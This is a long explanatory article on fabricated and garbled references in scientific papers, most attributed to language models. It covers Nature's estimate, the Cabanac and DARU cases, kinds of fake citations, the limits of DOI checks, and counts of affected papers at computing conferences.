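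The biomedical audit suggests a smaller deduction. CIDRAP gives the audit's 2023 rate as one in 2,828 papers, about a sixth of the 2025 rate. If a sixth of *Nature*'s 65 cases were likewise ordinary errors, about 54 would remain, and the projection would be about 95,000. Both calculations take their baseline from a different kind of literature, so they are only plausibility checks. They still suggest using "tens of thousands" for publications with AI-generated references and keeping "more than 110,000" for those with invalid references of any origin.

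Naddaf and Quill rely instead on the kinds of error. Morley told them that the citation problems his team saw in 2025 differ from those it found before language models became widespread, and that this points to AI as a leading cause. The claim is plausible, since carelessness alone rarely produces a reference to an article that doesn't exist. But neither Morley nor *Nature* has published the earlier data, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the difference is or how many older publications the comparison covers.

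Using the AI-like look of the errors in the 65 cases as evidence is also somewhat circular, because Grounded AI ranked the publications partly by how closely their errors resembled those in papers it had generated with AI. The top-ranked publications would therefore contain AI-like errors in any year, even one before ChatGPT existed. The resemblance shows that the ranking worked as intended, but only a comparison with an earlier year can show how often people make the same errors unaided.

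Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia audit, agrees with Morley about the change in errors but is more cautious about its cause. Topaz told 林 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that earlier errors were mostly careless mistakes, such as wrong page numbers, in references to real articles. But Topaz also said that the audit established only that the problem exists, not what causes it. Topaz thinks that paper mills and changes in indexing and peer review contributed too, and that these causes reinforce one another. When a paper mill uses a chatbot, for example, both the mill and AI contribute to the problem.

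In a single case, the best evidence is often the author's own account. Topaz described using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking all the references because such tools invent them. A journal editor still found a nonexistent reference that the chatbot had inserted during the editing. Without Topaz's account, that reference would have looked the same as one a dishonest author had made up.

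Most of the 65 publications probably contain AI-generated references. Linardon and colleagues, among others, have shown that language models produce this kind of entry in large numbers, and the studies that compare years find a steep rise in such entries after the models became popular. But this conclusion depends on research outside *Nature*'s sample, and nobody can give the exact share.

### Responses to the estimate

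There seems to be no detailed published criticism of the projection. Zhao and colleagues cite the feature when they warn that references to unusual sources, such as non-English journals and news outlets, cause false alarms that often have to be resolved by hand. This warning mostly supports *Nature*'s use of a manual check. They also complain that most existing studies cover a few venues where AI use is especially high. That complaint applies less to *Nature*'s sample than to the conference studies, because the sample covered every subject that the five publishers handle.

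Naddaf and Quill do not report that any of the publishers disputed the result, although the publishers had the most obvious reason to. Spokespeople for all five said the publishers already check references during screening and editing, and intended to investigate the publications the analysis had flagged. Taylor & Francis said its ethics and integrity team was already looking into some of them. Such investigations can include asking authors for drafts and an account of the tools they used, which neither Veracity nor *Nature*'s reporters could get from a published reference list.

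## The dental paper that cited an article Guillaume Cabanac never published

*Nature*'s feature opens with a case in which an author explained where a faulty reference came from. Naddaf and Quill report that early in 2026 Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited one of his publications. Cabanac studies fabricated research papers, a subject that rarely comes up in dentistry. He looked at the reference and didn't recognise it as his own.

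### The reference and the real work

The dental paper had appeared on 3 January. In *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices*, Duane, Ashley and Larkin (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could do the job of a spreadsheet that estimates a dental practice's carbon emissions. They used fictitious figures for one practice and tried three prompts. When they asked only for a carbon footprint, ChatGPT's reply contained no questions about the practice and gave a total of 675 tonnes a year. When they supplied a list of questions and emission factors, the total was 32.86 tonnes, compared with 32.85 from the spreadsheet.

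The authors knew that ChatGPT invents references. One of their criteria for judging its answers was whether the references were verifiable, and they warned about the problem in their introduction, citing a real article on the subject. In the next paragraph, they wrote that ChatGPT may overlook little-cited datasets, leave out whole categories of environmental information or be biased by ranking algorithms. Their source was reference 11, the one that puzzled Cabanac. It resembles a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) that he wrote with Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov.

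| Field | Reference 11 as printed | The real work |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cabanac, Labbé, Magazinov | The same, in the same order |
| Year | 2021 | 2021 |
| Title | Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science | The same |
| Subtitle | None | Evidence of critical issues affecting established journals |
| Published in | *Nature* | The preprint server arXiv, never in a journal |
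| DOI | Does not lead to the preprint | Leads to the preprint |

The missing subtitle is trivial, but the wrong journal makes the work look far more authoritative than it is, because *Nature* sends its research papers to referees and nobody had refereed the preprint. A language model could easily make this substitution. *Nature* has covered Cabanac's work, as Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) mentions, so the journal's name probably appears near his in the training text. This is a guess, since nobody has published the exchange in which the model suggested the reference.

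The reference is a borderline example to open the feature with. No such *Nature* article exists, and Naddaf and Quill call the reference invalid. But the web search in *Nature*'s own manual check would have found the preprint with the same title, and the checker would probably have accepted the reference. Linardon and colleagues would have classified it as a real reference with errors.

The dental paper's list has another faulty entry. Reference 18 attributes "Pre-train prompting for few-shot learning" to six authors, but its link leads to a differently titled survey by the same six people, which is also listed as reference 19. Naddaf and Quill do not mention reference 18.

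### Cabanac and the tortured phrases

In the preprint, *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected odd wordings that suspect papers used in place of standard technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "irregular timberland" for random forest, a machine-learning method. They suspected that authors were using software that rewrites text automatically, which can hide copied text from plagiarism detectors. When they fed the correct terms to Spinbot, a free tool that swaps words for synonyms, it produced the same tortured phrases.

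In May 2021, the three researchers searched for 30 of these phrases and found the most matching papers in an Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. They then ran a detector of machine-written text on the abstracts of 389 papers the journal had accepted in under 30 days. Of these, 81% scored at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 other Elsevier abstracts from that year. But 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts also scored that high after Google Translate translated them into English, so a high score may only reflect machine translation.

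Cabanac and colleagues also read several of the papers closely. One, on blockchain and finance, cited works that they could not identify or that did not exist. Its links were broken or led to unrelated publications. The main text attributed reference 4 to "Kiyoshi Erwang", but the reference list gave the authors as "T.D. Chaudhry, Gauche". The paper went online in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and its reference list contains tortured phrases too, so a rewriting tool may have mangled real entries. Cabanac and colleagues left the suspect papers out of their own reference list to avoid distorting the scholarly record with more citations.

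Cabanac and other researchers turned the method into the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches the scientific literature for tortured phrases. A person then checks each flagged paper, because a legitimate paper can contain the phrases too. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article on the problem in visualisation research, quotes so many examples that its author expected the program to flag it. According to CNRS News, published by the French national research agency, about fifty "detectives", who are researchers and enthusiasts, find new phrases for Cabanac to add. They report suspect papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research.

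By October 2023, according to Retraction Watch, Cabanac had also flagged more than 30 papers on PubPeer for signs of undeclared ChatGPT use. He has since helped develop bibCheck, a tool for checking references. He therefore recognised the dental reference at once as a likely hallucination, which many other researchers would not have done.

### The correction and Duane's explanation

Cabanac believes papers with hallucinated references do not belong in the literature. He reported this one on PubPeer in January, and in March the journal corrected the paper to cite the preprint.

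Readers can now find the cited work, but it does not support the claim it is cited for, unless the journal also changed that claim. Cabanac and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT became public, and did not discuss how a chatbot selects environmental data.

Brett Duane, the paper's first author, is a public-dental-health researcher at Trinity College Dublin. He told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped identify possible references, all of which were "independently reviewed and verified". He said reference 11 was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that got into the paper by accident during drafting. He added that it did not affect the conclusions, and he seems to be right, because they rest on comparing ChatGPT's answers with the spreadsheet's, and reference 11 supports only a remark in the introduction.

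It is harder to see how the authors could have verified every reference and still included this one. They may have checked the suggestions they collected, while this reference entered the draft another way. For example, a co-author could have pasted in a paragraph containing it after the others had finished checking.

Someone may have checked reference 11, but only by searching for its title. That search finds a real paper by the right three people, and a busy author could easily stop there. Opening the DOI would have revealed the mistake, and reading the abstract would have shown that the preprint was about something else. The journal's referees and editors also missed the mistake.

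Whichever explanation is right, checking references while collecting them misses any added to the draft later. Authors need to check the final list just before submission, and to open each work rather than only confirm that its title exists.

### The articles credited to Oransky and Bik

On 13 November 2025, two months before the dental paper appeared, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper that credited several well-known critics of bad research with articles they never wrote. Springer Nature publishes the journal for the Tehran University of Medical Sciences. The paper's nine authors criticised PubPeer as vulnerable to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism".

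Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that five of the paper's 17 references do not appear to exist and that three others have incorrect DOIs or links. One of the five credits a *Nature* article to Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch. Another names as an author Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for finding duplicated images in papers. For Better Science, a polemical blog that attacks the paper's authors, quotes all five references and reports that Bik denied writing the article.

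| Credited to | Title of the non-existent article | Supposed source | Where the link leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elisabeth Bik | The dark side of post-publication peer review | *STAT News*, 2016 | Nowhere |
| Ivan Oransky | A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research | *Nature*, 2019 | Nowhere |
| Jaime Teixeira da Silva | The weaponization of publishing | *Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2017 | Not reported |
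| John Ioannidis | A new era of hyper-skepticism in science | *Journal of Orthopaedic Research*, 2021 | A study of bone death in rabbits' hips |
| David Vaux | Scientific misconduct: the elephant in the room | *FEBS Journal*, 2023 | An interview with a biochemist |

Unlike the dental reference, these entries do not seem to be garbled versions of real works. The people named in them are real, and most have written about research integrity, so a reader who knows the field might find the titles believable.

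The authors wrote in the acknowledgements that they had used an AI tool for "partial language editing" and had reviewed the content. Mohammad Abdollahi, the last author, gave Retraction Watch a different account, saying that the two authors who edited the paper last had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes and that this had "caused issues". If so, the attempt to check the list may have added the false entries. Abdollahi also said that the journal's software had found neither plagiarism nor AI-generated text, but passing those tests does not show that the cited works exist.

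On 19 November, six days after publication, the journal added an editor's note saying that the editor-in-chief had become aware of concerns and that any appropriate action would follow an investigation. The editor-in-chief was Abdollahi, one of the paper's own authors. He told Retraction Watch that he had been "really blind to the submission process". Maria Hodges, a publishing director at Springer Nature, called the case complex and noted that an external party owns the journal. She said the publisher was trying to clarify both the references and the editorial handling.

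Retraction Watch was not neutral in covering this case, because Oransky is also on the board of the foundation behind PubPeer and Vaux is on the board of Retraction Watch's parent organisation. But anyone can confirm that the links fail or lead to the wrong articles.

### Who notices, and when nobody would

Google Scholar's alerts notify researchers of citations in papers they would never read. Cabanac does not follow dental research, so he probably would not have seen the reference without the alert. He could also be sure it was wrong because he knows what he has published, while a librarian who can't find an article has to allow for gaps in the databases.

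The alert may have worked only because the reference was nearly correct. Google Scholar has to connect a reference with an author's work before it can notify the author. The dental paper gave three correct names and a correct title, so the program probably matched them to the real preprint. An invented title has no real paper to match, so alerts may miss wholly invented references unless the program links its record of the invented work to the author's profile.

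Retraction Watch learned of the *DARU* paper from a tip. The paper criticised PubPeer, whose users routinely check papers for faults, and they soon posted dozens of comments on it. The same references in a paper on an obscure drug might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Even an author who gets an alert may ignore it. Someone whose work attracts hundreds of citations a month can't inspect them all, and may not remember the title of every article from a long career. Researchers also benefit from high citation counts, so they have little reason to question an extra one. Alerts don't help if the named author has died or never existed, as may be true of "Kiyoshi Erwang".

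References sometimes cite a real work under the wrong names. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that cited an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed it to four other people. Baak told Retraction Watch that it was "definitely the article that we wrote, but not the author team". An alert that relied on names would not have reached Baak. It could also miss a paper's co-authors when a language model gives the correct first author and invents the rest, which was the most common mistake in the tests by Topaz and colleagues.

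If nobody named in a reference objects, the mistake may come to light only when a reader looks for the cited work. This happened with the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* paper. Retraction Watch reports that a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two of its references and asked the hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite checked the journal issues where the articles should have been, found completely different articles and began to suspect that the references were fake.

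## What the fake references look like

To show why readers fall for fabricated references, Naddaf and Quill printed one and labelled its parts. An AI model generated it in what the feature calls "a 2025 study". That study is almost certainly the GPT-4o experiment by Linardon and colleagues, the only experiment of this kind that the feature describes. The reference is not from any of the 65 publications in *Nature*'s count.

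### One fake, field by field

The reference credits three psychologists with a review of single-session interventions, which are treatments designed to help someone in one meeting or online session.

| Field | In the reference | What is real |
|---|---|---|
| First author | J. L. Schleider | Jessica Schleider studies single-session interventions for young people |
| Co-authors | M. R. Abel, J. R. Weisz | Both have published with Schleider |
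| Year | 2022 | Schleider published 17 peer-reviewed articles that year, but not this one |
| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions | No such article exists, but real titles contain some of the same words |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | The journal exists and covers this subject |
| Volume | 18 | This is the correct volume for 2022 |
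| Pages | 351–378 | The range is plausible for the volume |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | It begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads nowhere |

The fake closely resembles real work listed in Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Schleider, Abel and Weisz did write a paper together, in that order, about a trial of a single-session intervention for anxiety and depression, but it appeared in 2019 in a different journal. In 2020, Schleider and three other colleagues published "Future directions in single-session youth mental health interventions".

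*Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* has also published a review by Schleider, *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025), but in volume 21 and with seven different co-authors. Its title and the fake one begin with the same five words. GPT-4o may have been trained on an early version, but those words are also the usual name for Schleider's subject, so the match could be chance.

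The volume number is easy to get right because the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* publishes one volume a year. Volume 18 is from 2022, according to the journal's contents page (Annual Reviews, 2022), and a model that has seen a few references to the journal can continue the pattern.

The DOI is partly predictable too. The digits 10.1146 identify the publisher, Annual Reviews, and "annurev-clinpsy" identifies the journal. Both recur in many references, so a model has many examples to learn from. The last twelve digits belong to one article, and nobody can work them out from its title or authors. A model that has not memorised them can only produce digits that look right.

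### From complete invention to a wrong journal

Joe Shockman of Grounded AI calls composites like the Schleider reference "Frankenstein" citations, and his colleague Morley calls them "Franken-references". The table shows six types of faulty reference, each with an example from a published paper. The Goldin example comes from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, and the others come from Morley. GPTZero sells a tool for checking references, and NeurIPS is a leading AI conference.

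| Type | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | "Hearing loss in patients with chronic kidney disease", *Journal of Nephrology*, 2022 | The article does not seem to exist |
| Real author, invented title | Claudia Goldin, "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap", *American Economic Review*, 2014 | Goldin, a famous economist, has no work with this title, and an unrelated article is on those pages |
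| Real title, wrong authors | Gofflot, Chartoire, Vasseur and others, "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells" | Guénantin, Briand, Capel and others wrote it |
| Real paper, wrong journal | Kramer and Boelk on conflict in hospice families, in a social-work journal | It appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management* |
| Real DOI, non-existent paper | A paper on ultrasound-guided biopsy of thyroid nodules | The DOI opens a different article |
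| Real paper, bad DOI | A trial of light treatment after tooth bleaching | The DOI is invalid |

Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur are real researchers. Their names appear in exactly this form at the start of a 2007 article in *Cell* about gene expression in the brain. The false entry therefore combines a real title with a real list of authors from a different paper.

Some of the NeurIPS references consist almost entirely of details from real papers. One credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM", a method for predicting which adverts people will click on. It takes its authors, year and conference from one real paper and its title from another. Another reference takes most of its authors from one paper, its title from a second and its preprint number from a third.

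Counts of each type differ between analyses. Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 references by hand in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classing 66 as total fabrications that didn't overlap with any real work and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The main fault in four others was a working identifier that led to a different paper.

The figure of 66 is probably too high. One reference classed as a total fabrication is "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", by Mehdi Azabou and others. After GPTZero published its list, the researchers who had cited it said they had meant "Mine your own view", a real 2021 preprint whose first author is Azabou. The entry therefore referred to a real paper and named its first author correctly, but nobody could have identified the paper with confidence from the title given.

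Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined more than one kind of fault, and treats this as a critical finding. But the coding method gave every reference a primary and a secondary fault, so this result was almost inevitable.

The mix was different in computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. Researchers used programs and some manual screening to narrow these to 464 suspects, then searched for each one by hand. They confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen were wholly invented. The other 17 had real titles, but seven had some false authors and ten had only false authors.

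At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on teaching computing, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. They appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers.

Part of the difference between the two collections comes from the search methods. GPTZero's tool flags references that it cannot find online, which favours wholly invented works. The computing-education team also looked for references whose titles matched a real paper but whose authors did not, so it was likely to find more hybrids.

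### What a DOI can and cannot prove

When a reader opens a DOI, a central register redirects the browser to the page the publisher has listed for it. Nothing in this process checks whether that page matches the title in the reference.

Whether an invented DOI works depends largely on how the publisher numbers its articles. If a journal uses short serial numbers, like the 22335 at the end of the DOI in the thyroid reference, an invented number can easily belong to another article. An invented string of twelve digits, like the one in the Schleider reference, will almost never lead to an article. arXiv numbers its preprints by year, month and a serial number, so a plausible invented number very often leads to a real paper.

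The results of Linardon and colleagues show that checking DOIs is an unreliable way to detect fabricated references. A program that checked only for a working link would have passed 21 of the 33 fabricated references with DOIs. A stricter program that checked whether the DOI led to the work described would have flagged all 33. But it would also have flagged 51 of the 135 genuine references with DOIs, because those DOIs were wrong, so most of the 84 references it flagged would have been to real works.

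Those references all came from a language model. A list that a person compiled carefully should have fewer wrong DOIs but also fewer fakes, so a wrong DOI could still be weak evidence of fabrication. Many older articles and books have no DOI, so checking DOIs can't show whether references to them are real.

### Signs of fabrication

Some fabricated references are easy to spot. GPTZero's list includes works by "Firstname Lastname and Others", "John Doe and Jane Smith", and "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". Several preprint numbers end in "XXXX" instead of digits. One conference paper supposedly starts on page 1234 and has a DOI ending in 001234.

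*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives similar examples from conferences on language processing. One reference credits a preprint with the serial number 12345 to "Y. Zhang and Others", but that number belongs to a real paper by someone else. Another describes a preprint as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", although the paper citing it appeared at a conference in 2025, when the outcome was already known.

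A person can produce some of these oddities without AI. BibTeX, a program that many computer scientists use to format references, turns "and others" into "et al.", but it treats a capitalized "Others" as a surname. An author might also type "Firstname Lastname" as a reminder to fill in the names later. GPTZero's staff thought that both entries with that name might cite real papers but give the wrong year. Ansari attributes them to a language model that failed to fill in a template. That is possible, but the entries alone don't show whether a model or a person left the placeholder.

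Ansari recorded placeholders as a main or secondary fault in only six of the 100 references, so a reference list without them may still contain fakes.

Page and volume numbers are more useful because most references to journal articles include them and readers can check them. One entry on GPTZero's list cites volume 14 of *The Journal of Trading*, which has no volume 14. *Testing Our Foundations* cites "K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA" as pages 974–980 of the 2023 SIGCSE proceedings. The cited paper is real and appeared in those proceedings, but no paper there starts on page 974. All four authors listed in the reference are also wrong.

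A wrong page number alone may be a typo. It is stronger evidence of fabrication when other fields are wrong in ways a typo cannot explain, as with those four authors.

### Looking for one work by hand

The same study describes one search from start to finish. A 2025 paper cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36–42 of the 2020 SIGCSE proceedings.

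1. **Identifier.** The reference has no DOI, so there is no link to test. This is not evidence either way.
2. **Title.** The researchers found no work with this title. The reference is now suspicious, but the title could be garbled, or the databases could lack the paper.
3. **Proceedings.** No paper in the 2020 proceedings starts on page 36. The reference is therefore wrong as printed, although the authors could have meant a paper published somewhere else.
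4. **Author.** The name in the reference is "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", with "et al." in the middle. Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher in this field and one of the authors of *Testing Our Foundations*, so the team was unusually well placed to know whether such a paper existed.

The researchers could check the place that the reference names, and the paper is not there, so it is reasonable to conclude that it does not exist.

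The team called a suspect reference fabricated only if repeated searches found no valid publication matching it and the entry contained demonstrably false details. Missing information, such as two omitted authors, did not count as false, but listing someone who had not written the paper did.

Sakai and colleagues used a somewhat different rule. They counted a reference if they could find no matching paper, for instance because a search returned only the paper that cited it. They also counted it if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the page numbers.

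The choice of rule matters for another reference in the same 2025 paper, to "Conversing with Copilot: Exploring Prompt Engineering for Solving CS1 Problems Using Natural Language". A title search finds a real paper, but it appeared in 2023 instead of 2024 and has three different authors. The computing-education team treated the reference as fabricated because its authors were false. Linardon and colleagues would have done the same, but *Nature*'s checkers would probably have accepted the reference.

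### Genuine works that look fake

Of the 464 suspects in the computing-education study, 434 did not meet the team's definition of a fabricated reference. Such false alarms often have mundane causes. In one part of the study, the researchers examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the paper with that title. Of these, 229 were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the publisher's database. One database entry, for example, gave the surname "Chesñevar" as "Ches nevar". Anyone investigating a suspect reference should therefore start by reading it in the paper that cites it.

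Reports by committees caused another 150 mismatches. One reference credits *Computing Curricula 2020* to "CC Taskforce", while another lists four people, beginning with A. Clear. The two references have no author in common, yet both refer to the same real report.

Books need different searches from journal articles. Linardon and colleagues used WorldCat, a combined catalogue of many libraries, as well as the usual article databases. Even if the catalogue lists a book, it may not have a separate record for the cited chapter, so the checker may need to see the table of contents.

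A translated article may be easier to find by author than by title, because names change little in translation. The checker can then use the year, volume and pages to find the article in the journal's contents list, if a regional journal has an accessible one.

Shmatko and colleagues use "Deep learning", a well-known article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, to show how typing errors differ from fabrication. An entry that misspells the title as "Deep leaning" but gives the right authors, journal and volume is only flawed. They would call an entry hallucinated if it credited the article to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in a journal called *Science & Nature*.

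But people also copy larger errors from databases. Sakai and colleagues found a real paper whose title in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, stops at "for natural", omitting "language generation tasks". They found another whose first author, Alex Ray, is missing from both Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. An author who copied either record would print a faulty reference without using a language model.

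### Why specialists miss them

A psychologist who knows the research on single-session interventions would recognise Schleider and Weisz as frequent co-authors and expect a review in a journal like this one. This knowledge makes the fake reference more convincing, because a language model generates references from the same associations between names, topics and journals. A reader from another field wouldn't recognise the names or the journal and would have to look the article up.

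To spot the fake from memory, a reader has to know that no such paper exists, which is much harder than recognising a real one. Schleider could do it at once, and perhaps a close collaborator could too. Sakai and colleagues similarly say that only people whose expertise is very close to the cited work may notice. Even a reviewer who has read most of the field will assume that an unfamiliar title is one they missed.

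The fakes usually appear among real references. In about two-thirds of the affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found, their program flagged only one or two references. If one of a paper's 40 references is fake, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

Ansari argues that fabricated references get past reviewers because they pass several quick tests at once, with a title that fits the subject, familiar names and a working link. This may explain why a reviewer who looks at an entry accepts it, but it cannot explain how "Firstname Lastname" got through NeurIPS, where three to five experts reviewed each paper. In that case, probably none of the reviewers read the reference list closely.

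## Counts at computer-science conferences

Most counts of faulty references come from computer science, where papers are usually free to download. Conferences on language technology are especially easy to study because their papers are in a free archive, the ACL Anthology. Sakai and colleagues used it to check the 2024 and 2025 papers from ACL (the main meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics), NAACL (its North American counterpart) and EMNLP (a conference on empirical methods). The six sets of proceedings, including workshops, contained 17,842 papers and 741,656 references.

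### How Sakai and colleagues narrowed the search

The team kept only references that mentioned an ACL conference or the preprint server arXiv, since its main databases covered those works. A program then compared each title with the database records and scored the similarity:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer title)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. "Deep leaning" needs one extra letter to become "Deep learning", which has 13 characters, so the score is 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. The program flagged a reference if no record scored at least 0.9, so this typo would pass. The real title that Semantic Scholar cuts short at "for natural" loses 26 of its 86 characters and scores 0.70, so the program would flag it.

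A fixed threshold allows fewer errors in short titles. Two typos in "Deep learning" trigger a flag, while a 100-character title can have ten wrong characters and pass. The program also ignored authors at this stage, so a real title with invented authors scored 1 and nobody looked at it.

The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, about one paper in six. The researchers checked these papers by hand, using any link, identifier or page number in the reference, or searching for the title if there was none. They stopped checking a paper once they confirmed one bad reference, so they counted affected papers rather than fabricated references.

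| Conference | Papers | Affected papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | 1,561 | 2 | 0.1% |
| ACL 2024 | 2,721 | 7 | 0.3% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,954 | 11 | 0.4% |
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |

The total rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The share of papers that the program flagged without a confirmed problem rose only from 14.0% to 15.5%, so a noisier program can't explain the increase.

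At NAACL and ACL in 2025, about half of the affected papers came from workshops, which are usually less selective. At EMNLP, 105 of the 154 affected papers were in the main conference or in Findings, a companion publication for other accepted papers. In the main conference, 3.3% of papers were affected, four times the rate at ACL earlier that year.

Sakai and colleagues also ran the program on submissions that authors had made public during review. It flagged 30% of those from the round leading to ACL 2025 and 24% of those from the round leading to EMNLP, compared with 18% and 19% of the papers in the proceedings. Reviewers may therefore have rejected some of the worst papers. But the team did not confirm these flags by hand, and fewer than a fifth of the submissions were public.

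### How flags add up

A single flag is weak evidence, but several in one paper are stronger. The accidents that cause false alarms rarely happen repeatedly in the same paper, whereas an author who pastes in a chatbot's reading list can add several bad references at once. The manual check showed this difference between papers with one flag and papers with several.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers checked | Papers affected | Share affected |
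|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

Each additional flag, up to four, roughly tripled the odds that a paper was affected. Sakai and colleagues recommend looking more closely at any paper with three or four flags.

Checking only papers with four or more flags would save a lot of work but miss most of the affected papers. An organiser would examine 77 papers and find 59 affected ones, missing the other 236. More than half of the missed papers had only one flag, and finding them meant checking 2,256 papers.

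### Four supercomputing conferences

In a smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four unnamed conferences on high-performance computing, the field that deals with supercomputers. The 2021 proceedings predate ChatGPT.

Their program extracted the references from each PDF and searched six sources, including Crossref and Google Books. If it found nothing, the researchers searched by hand, much as *Nature*'s team did.

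Faulty titles fell into three grades. The count excluded minor errors, such as misspellings and a few missing words, because these were common in every year. A "rephrased title" had the same meaning as the real one, and the work was in the cited place. A "mysterious citation" had a title unlike that of any known paper, and the cited place did not exist or held an unrelated paper.

Bienz and colleagues found no rephrased titles or mysterious citations in the 2021 proceedings. In the 2025 proceedings, they found both at all four conferences, in between just under 2% and nearly 6% of papers. Their abstract gives 2–6% as the rate for mysterious citations, but their results section gives this range for the two faults together, so the share of papers that cited a non-existent work may be lower. The proceedings were also small, ranging from fewer than 50 papers to more than 100, so one affected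 paper in the smallest would be over 2% of the total.

In one paper, more than half of the references could not be found. Another paper cited a title that was missing from the stated proceedings but appeared on ResearchGate, a website where anyone can post a paper. Somebody had uploaded that document on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and it had empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. Bienz and colleagues still classed the reference as mysterious, although someone who only searched for the title might have accepted it.

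All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and no paper listed references among those uses. But one paper, whose authors had disclosed AI help only with grammar, included a web address with a tag naming ChatGPT as its source.

### Two counts at NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero compiled its list of 100 references by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko and colleagues give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, and Ansari gives 53. Either figure is about 1.1% of the papers scanned. One paper contained 13 of the 100 references.

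GPTZero's definition is broad enough to include real works with authors added or dropped. One entry on the list cites a real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. *Nature*'s checkers would probably have accepted that entry. But the 1.1% figure is also a minimum, because GPTZero's staff say they found hundreds of such references and published only 100 confirmed ones.

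A second team, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), found a much higher rate. *Phantom References* reports that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Some of the affected papers had won awards. The team counted works that do not exist and entries with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored wrong years and venues.

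Their program, RefChecker, searches several databases, then searches the web for any references it could not resolve. Badalova and Mayr tested a tool of that name, apparently the same one, and it flagged about half of the valid references. The conference count should be more reliable because it leaves out many small discrepancies. Still, Russinovich and colleagues describe the references only as "likely" hallucinated, whereas a person checked each one on GPTZero's list.

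### Does a fake reference discredit the paper?

The NeurIPS board replied to GPTZero in a statement to *Fortune*, which Goldman (2026) quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it for a formatted reference. The reference to Mehdi Azabou's preprint, which the authors later corrected, may have gone wrong in this way.

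The reply angered Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University who signs with only a first name. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) argues that references are evidence for a paper's claims, so an invented one should be treated like an invented experimental result, even if it was an accident and the rest of the paper is sound. Machine-learning researchers know that language models make things up, so in Jessica's view, those who use one for references without checking the output are not making accuracy a priority.

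But a story in the same post supports the board's case. Shortly before a deadline, a friend of Jessica's asked a language model to fix the formatting of a correct reference list. The model added a non-existent paper and listed the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers. The friend should have checked the list again, but the mistake is weak evidence about whether the experiments in the friend's own paper were sound.

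Sakai and colleagues also oppose penalising authors after publication. They argue that the affected papers were accepted for their contributions, and that voluntary corrections are a better remedy. Bienz and colleagues are less forgiving, and say that readers who find a false reference can only assume either deliberate fabrication or unverified AI text throughout the paper.

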